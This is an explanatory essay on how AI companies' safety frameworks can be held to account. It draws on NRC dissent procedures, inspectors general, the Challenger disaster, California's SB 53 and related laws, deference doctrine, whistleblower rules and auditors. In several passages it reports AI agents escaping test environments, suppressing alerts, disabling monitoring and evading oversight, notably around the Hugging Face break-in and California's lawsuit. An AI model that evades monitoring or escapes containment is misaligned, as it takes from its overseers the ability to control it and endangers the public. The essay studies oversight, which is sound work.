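An employee who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a differing professional opinion. Under the procedure in force from 2023, a programme manager first checks that the objection is eligible and assigns it to a senior manager, usually the head of an office. A panel of knowledgeable employees reviews the objection and makes recommendations. The senior manager then decides and must explain the decision to the employee. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

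The NRC (2023) also lets employees prepare their case during working hours, and a manager can file it for someone who wants to stay anonymous. Employees keep their right to go to the inspector general or Congress. They must carry out their assigned work under the final decision, even if they disagree with it.

The main weakness is how the panel is chosen. The employee can nominate one member of a panel of at least three, so the employee's sympathisers will not have a majority, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out. That is reasonable in itself, because employees should not judge their own cases. But managers choose the other members, and a manager makes the final decision. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) reports a former employee's account of a case in which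 a panel member had to check his own calculations.

### How often formal dissent changes a decision

The NRC does not appear to have published a full count of the decisions that staff objections changed. The best partial evidence is its *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), for which five managers and a union representative read all 47 case files since 1994. They recommended awards for two employees whose objections had led to "changed and improved regulatory decisions", which suggests that objections changed decisions in at least about 4 per cent of cases.

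The true figure is probably higher, because the reviewers were looking for people who deserved recognition and set aside six who had already received enough. Adding those six to the seven they recommended for awards or letters of commendation gives 13 useful objections out of 47, or about 28 per cent. Some of these may have improved a decision without reversing it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 28 formal staff objections, called differing professional opinions, in about ten years (NRC, 2014). It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and seven of the nine who replied thought the process had added value to the final decision. The survey did not include filers who had left the agency, who may have left because they were unhappy.

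People who used the non-concurrence process were less satisfied. Only 32 per cent thought managers had fully considered their views, and 75 per cent reported poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The article does not give the number of respondents, and the 75 per cent figure may cover only people who reported some harm. The inspector general substantiated several complaints about performance reviews.

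Managers and dissenters also want different things from these procedures. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, sorted more than 400 complaints about them. Employees who had objected mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who ruled on objections mostly complained about the time the procedures took. People at the agency broadly agreed that it would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer. That is a fair reason, but it is also convenient for the agency, which doesn't count how often objections change its decisions.

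Delay would be a serious problem for an AI company. The NRC used to aim for a decision on a differing professional opinion within 135 business days, or about six months, and often missed that target. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after suspecting that it was Critical. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now ranks objections by their importance to safety and frees the reviewers from other work. The agency had piloted the faster approach on only two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. An AI company could plausibly meet such deadlines, but ranking objections quickly requires judgment, and managers could use the ranking to play down an awkward objection.

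### Inspectors general and internal auditors

A dissent procedure relies on an employee to come forward, but an inspector general can start an investigation without a complaint. Under a 1978 law, the president appoints the inspectors general of the largest US agencies with the Senate's consent. They have a right to see their agency's records, and they report to both Congress and the agency's head, who generally cannot stop their investigations.

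Inspectors general cannot order an agency to change a decision, but their findings can influence what it does. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found in 2000 that only nine of 27 employees who had used the dissent procedures thought the agency had directly addressed their issue. It also found that the NRC had no accurate list of formal dissents. The 2002 reviewers largely agreed with the audit and recommended putting one manager in charge of the programme, which the NRC later did.

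The independence of inspectors general depends on who can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

Internal auditors are the nearest equivalent in private companies. Under the profession's standards, the chief auditor answers to the board, which approves the auditor's appointment and removal. The chief auditor normally reports to executives on administrative matters such as expenses. The standards also say auditors should not review work they were recently responsible for. Anthropic promises to review regularly how it implements its framework, but does not specify who does the review or whether that person answers to the board.

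An auditor would struggle to decide whether a safeguard is "sufficient", because there is no fixed standard for that. But the auditor could check whether staff set the pass mark before the test, whether they used the same standard of proof for similar dangers, and whether anyone answered the objections. Those checks would have been useful for GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI used a stricter standard of proof for hacking than for autonomy.

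| Reviewer | Who makes the appointment? | What can the reviewer obtain? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of an Anthropic report | The company, though one must be a director if the report concerns the officer | An investigation and documented findings |
| NRC dissent panel | Managers, with one member nominated by the employee | A reasoned decision from a senior manager |
| Inspector general | The president, with the Senate's consent | The agency's records and a report to Congress |
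| Chief internal auditor | The board | The company's records and a hearing from directors |

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. NASA had an elaborate system of reviews, and engineers had warned of the danger the night before.

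Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 12°C (53°F), the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence during a conference call. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. Contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to launch, but some of the engineers felt they now had to prove it was unsafe.

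The engineers' evidence was also weaker than it could have been because they had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the undamaged flights, which made the effect of temperature much clearer. The O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights with joints at 17°C or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

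The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced the problem to 1981, when engineers first found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for. They investigated, concluded the joint still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this gradual process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules and not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

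Barbara Romzek and Melvin Dubnick, in *Accountability in the Public Sector* (1987), put more emphasis on who controlled the decision. They distinguished professional accountability, which defers to experts, from bureaucratic accountability, which relies on supervisors and rules, and from legal and political accountability to outsiders. NASA relied heavily on its experts in its early years. As budgets tightened and the agency promised more frequent flights, it relied more on managerial and political control, which Romzek and Dubnick thought poorly suited to such technical work.

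These explanations call for different remedies. If managers overrode sound expert judgment, the experts needed more power to stop a launch. If the experts had also grown used to the damage, a veto would not have been enough, and NASA also needed people who had not taken part in the earlier decisions. Both explanations are probably partly right, since the engineers accepted the damage for years but objected to launching in the cold on the final night.

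AI companies risk making a similar mistake when they treat an earlier release as evidence that the next one is safe. METR accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low partly because public use had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. This was reasonable evidence about that model, but it would be weaker evidence about a more capable one, just as successful flights in warm weather were weak evidence that a flight on a freezing morning would be safe.

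After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, investigators recommended a technical authority independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Harrison notes that NASA now separates the two kinds of authority. An AI company could do the same by giving the power to interpret thresholds to someone with no responsibility for release dates.

### Resignations and staff doubts in 2026

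Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reported that Hubinger still judged the risk from current models to be low. His reply was unusually frank, but it was one employee's view and not a formal response that the board had required.

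David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on safety frameworks, because he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he again said that OpenAI's culture was broken.

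Robinson's main objection was to OpenAI's use of trial and error, in which it releases models, looks for problems and improves its protections. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. This does not address his argument, because he was criticising the method of improving protections after each problem.

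Neither Coxon nor Robinson is reported to have alleged that an executive misread a particular threshold. Their resignations are evidence that informed people distrust the companies' general approach, but not that the ruling on Opus 4.6 or Astra was wrong. They also don't show that the internal channels failed, because an employee may leave without using them, and a channel for reporting breaches is a poor place to object to a company's whole strategy.

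The doubts that Axios reported on 24 November relate more directly to particular decisions. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

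The companies had not released these models, so the employees were not accusing anyone of wrongly approving them. But a director would learn more from 50 signed objections to a named model than from anonymous remarks to a journalist. A non-concurrence form would provide that information and require someone to explain why the release should go ahead anyway.

### What would work inside an AI company

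The non-concurrence process would transfer most easily. It takes few resources, it happens before the decision, and the company can keep the form secret if it contains dangerous details. Anthropic could invite staff comments on individual releases as well as Risk Reports, require written answers to serious objections, and send the objections and answers to the directors before the executives decide. OpenAI could do the same with recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group.

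A dissent panel would transfer less well to AI companies. An NRC employee can appeal a decision to someone above the manager who made it. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the decision and appoints the internal advisers, so a panel of those advisers would review the person who chose them. The board's Safety and Security Committee would have to choose the panel and hear the appeal instead. At Anthropic, neither the officer nor the chief executive should choose a panel that reviews an interpretation of the framework they have approved.

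Evaluators who own shares in their AI company can lose money by objecting to a release. The NRC has largely avoided this problem because ethics rules bar many of its employees from owning stock in the companies it regulates. Suppose an evaluator has shares worth $2 million, and delaying a release would cut the share price by 5 per cent. A successful objection would cost the evaluator $100,000. If the release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless, stopping it would save the evaluator an average of $20,000. An evaluator who cared only about money would stay quiet, even though the disaster would also hurt people who own no shares.

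Most evaluators presumably care about more than money, and many joined these companies because they worry about the risks. But colleagues on a review panel would have the same financial interest, so adding more reviewers would not offset it. The company could pay its reviewers and auditors in cash, or in shares they must hold for several years. It could also guarantee that objecting will never cost employees shares they have already earned.

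Anonymous reporting gives limited protection in specialised teams. If only four people ran a biology test, a detailed complaint about it will probably identify its author. Those employees need protection from the executives who set their pay, but a promise of no retaliation is hard to enforce if the same executives decide what counts as retaliation.

An inspector general would fail if the chief executive could appoint or dismiss them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could make the appointment, since its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The inspector could give the trustees technical help they may lack and let them examine a decision without waiting for executives to report it. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could make the appointment, although its members would need enough time and staff to act on the inspector's findings. The post would still be less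 secure than one created by law, because a company that creates it voluntarily can also abolish it.

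## Regulators, courts and outside reviewers

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. The developer can't abolish that office, as it could a post it had created itself. A judge hearing such a case may have to decide what the framework means, whatever the company's executives have concluded.

### What the laws require

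California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The company can still change its framework without asking anyone. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company that believes it is only clarifying a phrase may decide that the change isn't material and publish no justification, so companies now have a legal reason to call their changes clarifications.

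The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains almost the same duty as California's law. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as thresholds. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes a little further, requiring the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A regulator there could argue that a threshold that uses "many" without defining it isn't detailed enough. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

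Illinois followed in July 2026. Developers there must also comply with their published frameworks, and the state is the first to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The attorney general enforces the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

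Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act.

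These European duties apply whether or not a company has promised anything. If a company's framework tolerates too much risk, the Commission can find that the company broke the law even though it followed the framework. When California's attorney general enforces the duty to comply with a framework, the office has to start from what the company chose to promise.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
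|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Who enforces them | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to receive reports | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
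| Outside scrutiny | Company must describe its use of third parties | Company must describe its use of third parties | Annual audit | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |

The European fines are far larger than California's. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. A company that expected a month's delay to cost it more than that would have little financial reason to obey the Californian law. It might still obey because a finding that it broke the law would embarrass it and help others sue it.

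### What the good-faith clause protects

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework. The ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". This exception appears to protect any company that reads its own framework reasonably.

The clause creates an exception only to the subdivision on false statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision, which has no such exception. An analysis by the California State Assembly likewise describes the clause as a limit on the ban on misleading statements. New York's version has the same scope.

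Suppose a framework requires safeguards for every model at the High level. The company reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, so it omits them for a model without that autonomy and announces that it has complied. If a court found this reading wrong but reasonable, the company would probably escape a penalty for the announcement but could still face one for omitting the safeguards.

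A court might also accept the company's reasonable reading as correct, in which case the company never broke the framework. Or it might find a violation but set a smaller penalty because it considers an honest mistake less severe. SB 53 does not specify how much weight a court should give the company's own interpretation of its framework.

### The Midas Project's September accusation

In September 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog that had accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53, made new allegations. These were much easier to check than the earlier accusation, which depended on the meaning of "in conjunction with".

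In the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also committed to assigning each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra, and alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group published these allegations as an analysis, and there is no report that it filed them with a regulator.

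OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed all three models.

This answer works better for cyberattacks than for loss of control. Astra's Critical rating gives readers roughly the information a tier would have. But the Preparedness Framework does not include a loss-of-control assessment, according to the Midas Project, so there may be no equivalent result for that risk.

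SB 53 requires a company to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducts under its framework, and their results, when it releases a model. This makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that it promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. If OpenAI assigned a tier for that risk, it probably should have summarised the result. If it didn't assign one, it probably failed to follow its framework. Its best defence is that its other safety tests amounted to the same assessment under a different name.

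The dispute also raises the question of which document is legally binding. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description too. If a court held that only the newer document counted, OpenAI could break many of its older promises without violating this part of the law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

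California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an investigation into the July break-in at Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older parts of California law on its first page, but not SB 53.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing OpenAI on two legal grounds. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance law, which lets officials act against unreasonable interference with the rights of the public as a whole. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

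Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed protections during testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are unproven.

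Breaking an internal policy isn't illegal in itself. But if a company tells the public that it follows strict procedures and then ignores them, the breach can help show that its statements were deceptive. The test for deception under the Unfair Competition Law is whether members of the public were likely to be misled, so an ordinary reader's understanding of a promise would matter more than OpenAI's private understanding of it.

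The broader laws also cover events that SB 53 may miss. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico, that the break-in triggered none of SB 53's disclosure rules. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. In August OpenAI, which once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or testing.

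One category of reportable incident doesn't require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whether that was reportable depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the risk, so the statute, like the frameworks, leaves room for judgment.

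The older laws may also carry higher penalties. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and courts sometimes count hundreds of thousands of violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

### The dispute over documents

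California Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint, the office alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

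OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a lot about one incident and still withhold internal records about others.

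A court can order a company to produce emails and drafts, subject to legal privilege, and these could show what staff understood at the time. A watchdog has to work from what the company publishes. If a dispute like the February one reached this stage, the attorney general could ask when OpenAI's staff first noticed the autonomy condition, and whether they had noticed the missing safeguards by then.

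### Auer and the agency that reads its own rule

A judge with all the documents may still find a sentence that can be read two ways. The company will argue that it wrote the sentence and knows what it meant. American courts have spent decades deciding how much weight to give this argument when a government agency makes it.

In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), police sergeants in St. Louis claimed overtime pay. Federal rules denied overtime to certain salaried staff, but an employee whose pay was "subject to" deductions for poor work did not count as salaried. The police manual allowed such deductions, though the department rarely made them. The Secretary of Labor, whose department was responsible for the rule, told the Supreme Court that a theoretical possibility of deductions did not make the sergeants' pay "subject to" them. The justices unanimously accepted this reading because it was not "plainly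 erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation".

The case for such deference is that the agency knows the purpose of the rule, understands the subject better than a judge, and can apply one reading across the country. Without deference, courts might disagree for years about what a phrase means.

The legal scholar John Manning had attacked this kind of deference a year earlier, in *Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules* (1996). He pointed out that an agency interpreting a statute is reading text somebody else wrote, while an agency interpreting its own rule both makes the law and decides what it means. If courts defer, the agency has little reason to write clearly. It can issue a vague rule and later choose the meaning that suits it, without the public comment that a new rule would need. Manning wanted courts to give an agency's reading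 only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. Antonin Scalia, who wrote the *Auer* opinion, eventually agreed with him.

Agencies may not be writing vague rules to keep the power to interpret them. Daniel Walters's *The Self-Delegation False Alarm* (2019) measured the language of federal rules over time and found no sign that agencies wrote more vaguely in response to *Auer*, the 1997 decision under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of their own rules. Agencies also have reasons to be clear, since vague rules bring complaints from industry and make an agency's own staff harder to manage. AI companies also have staff to manage, but they face less pressure from industry complaints because they are the industry their frameworks regulate.

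### The limits in Kisor v. Wilkie

The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). The Department of Veterans Affairs had refused James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder in 1983. Kisor asked it to reopen the claim in 2006, and it granted benefits from that year, but he wanted them backdated to his original claim. This depended on whether newly found service records were "relevant", which the department took to mean relevant to the reason for its original refusal.

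The Court voted five to four not to overrule *Auer*, but it set conditions for deference. A judge must first use all the ordinary tools of interpretation and defer only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must be reasonable, must be its official position, and must draw on its expertise. It must also be a fair and considered judgment, which excludes an argument invented for a lawsuit or a new reading that unfairly surprises people who relied on the old one. The lower court then ruled against Kisor again, this time without deferring to the department.

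OpenAI's February note on autonomy would have trouble meeting these conditions even if OpenAI were a federal agency. Its reading was plausible and appeared in an official document, but deciding whether "in conjunction with" creates an exception takes knowledge of drafting more than knowledge of AI. OpenAI also announced the reading in the same document as the model that needed it, after outsiders had reason to expect the stricter rule, so a judge could reasonably call the reading a surprise.

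A judge would look more favourably on Anthropic's choice between doubling AI progress and doubling researchers' productivity as the measure for its threshold. Which measure better tracks the danger is a technical question, Anthropic explained its choice, and its board approved the change to the text. But the choice favoured the company, so a judge would still want to know whether Anthropic already expected its models to meet the threshold under the measure it rejected.

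### Why a company deserves less deference

The Court in *Kisor* based deference largely on a presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities in the rules it has authorised them to write. A company could make a similar argument under SB 53, since California let it write the thresholds in its own framework. But letting a company write its framework doesn't necessarily mean letting it decide whether it has complied. If it did, the requirement to "comply with" the framework would add very little to the requirement to publish it.

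Agencies also face controls that AI companies lack. They usually have to propose a rule publicly and answer comments, and their officials don't earn more when a particular product goes on sale. An AI company can fix an unclear sentence in its framework at its next board meeting, or sooner, so it has a weak claim to a judge's help if it leaves the sentence unclear and then benefits from the ambiguity.

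Courts sometimes defer to private organisations that interpret their own documents. In *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to the administrator of an employee benefit plan if the plan gives the administrator discretion to interpret its terms. A similar clause in Anthropic's policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer make judgment calls on interpretation. But in *MetLife v. Glenn* (2008), the Court added that when an insurer both decides claims and pays them, judges must count that conflict of interest against it. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same kind of conflict whenever a stricter reading of their own frameworks would delay a release.

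The sensible position is close to Manning's. A court should hear the company's reading but not accept it merely because the company wrote the text. It should give the reading more weight if the company published it early, applied it consistently and explained it well. It should listen most carefully on technical matters, such as whether a test measures long-range autonomy.

### Patrols and alarms

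A court can rule only on disputes that someone brings to it. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to learn what agencies are doing. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of their work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights they need to complain, and acts when they do.

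McCubbins and Schwartz thought politicians were sensible to prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols spend most of their time on conduct that breaks no rules and still miss many violations. If an agency makes 100 decisions a year, two of them wrong, an inspector who examines five at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. People harmed by a decision will often notice without an inspector's help.

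That reasoning doesn't fit AI safety frameworks well. Each leading company makes perhaps a dozen major release decisions a year, so an inspector could examine every one. The people a wrong decision would endanger usually can't raise an alarm, because if a company misreads a biology threshold, they won't notice any effect until someone uses the model to cause harm. Hugging Face did raise the alarm in July 2026, but only after the attack.

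Watchdogs can object sooner when a company fails to publish something it promised. The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's framework and three system cards to notice the missing tiers. It could not have used public documents to find the flaw in the answer options of Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that flaw because Anthropic gave it the questions.

In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the developers know they have no reliable way to control their systems. The plaintiffs can seek court orders without waiting for the attorney general to act. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which is hard when the main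 harm is in the future. An organisation can sometimes do this by showing that it diverted staff time to respond to the conduct.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are better placed than watchdogs to raise an alarm. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most evaluators. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An older California law gives other employees some protection.

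To be protected under SB 53, an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has broken the law. If the framework is ambiguous, an evaluator who reads a threshold more strictly than the company does could be protected even if a court later preferred the company's reading. The company, however, has no good-faith defence for failing to comply.

If the company punishes an employee who made a protected report, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. These rules protect employees more strongly than a company's own promise not to retaliate.

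The law also improves internal reporting by requiring large developers to accept anonymous reports, update the person who made each report monthly, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly. They must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it. OpenAI's framework has no separate route for complaints about the chief executive, but under this rule the other directors should still receive them.

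### Reviewers and auditors

Outside reviewers come closest to a patrol when they examine decisions without waiting for a complaint. METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports this way, and its reviews were better informed than any a watchdog could have written. It could question Anthropic and publish its disagreement. METR did much of what an accountability forum does, in Bovens's terms, but it could not impose consequences, and Anthropic decided how much METR could see.

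Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review, which makes the process less dependent on the company's executives. The European code gives outsiders a more secure role, since signatories must generally use independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They are exempt in some cases, such as when they search early enough and still can't find anyone qualified.

Annual audits in Illinois will be harder for a company to avoid, but the auditors will face the same problem as the courts. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against standards that an outside body wrote, whereas an AI auditor will check compliance with a safety framework that the client wrote and can amend. If the auditor accepts the client's reading of a term such as "sufficiently", the audit will show little more than that the company followed its own interpretation. An auditor should at least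 list the phrases that affected the result, give the reading used for each, and state whether another reasonable reading would have changed the conclusion.

The client may also choose and pay the auditor, who will want to be hired again. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. California has taken a smaller step. Two laws signed in September 2026 set criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations and require the state to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). After that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits these laws cover.

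OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) groups California with Connecticut and Virginia, which have similar schemes. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Auditors could eventually work from such regulations as well as the company's own text.

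### When the government makes the decision

Government testers can see more than most outsiders, but they usually only advise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to keep working for long periods, and the UK's AI Security Institute warned about Astra's ability to evade monitoring, but OpenAI decided what to do with both findings.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary arrangement giving officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored the models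 on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

For those 19 days, it made no difference how Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer read their policy. They had approved the models, but an official with different powers overruled their approval. No attorney general, auditor or trustee had come close to doing that. The episode showed that a government can act within days if it has a power that applies directly to the product.

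The withdrawal did not settle what any threshold meant, because the government used its own legal authority and did not need to find that Anthropic had misread "significantly help" or any other phrase. A company that wanted to avoid another withdrawal would therefore learn more from officials' private requests than from its own published framework.

Moving the decision to the government also didn't make it easier for the public to judge. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the testing arrangement. Courts can do little about this, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it generally can't ask a judge to strike down the decision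 for being poorly justified. The European Commission can also withdraw a model, but it has to state its reasons, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.
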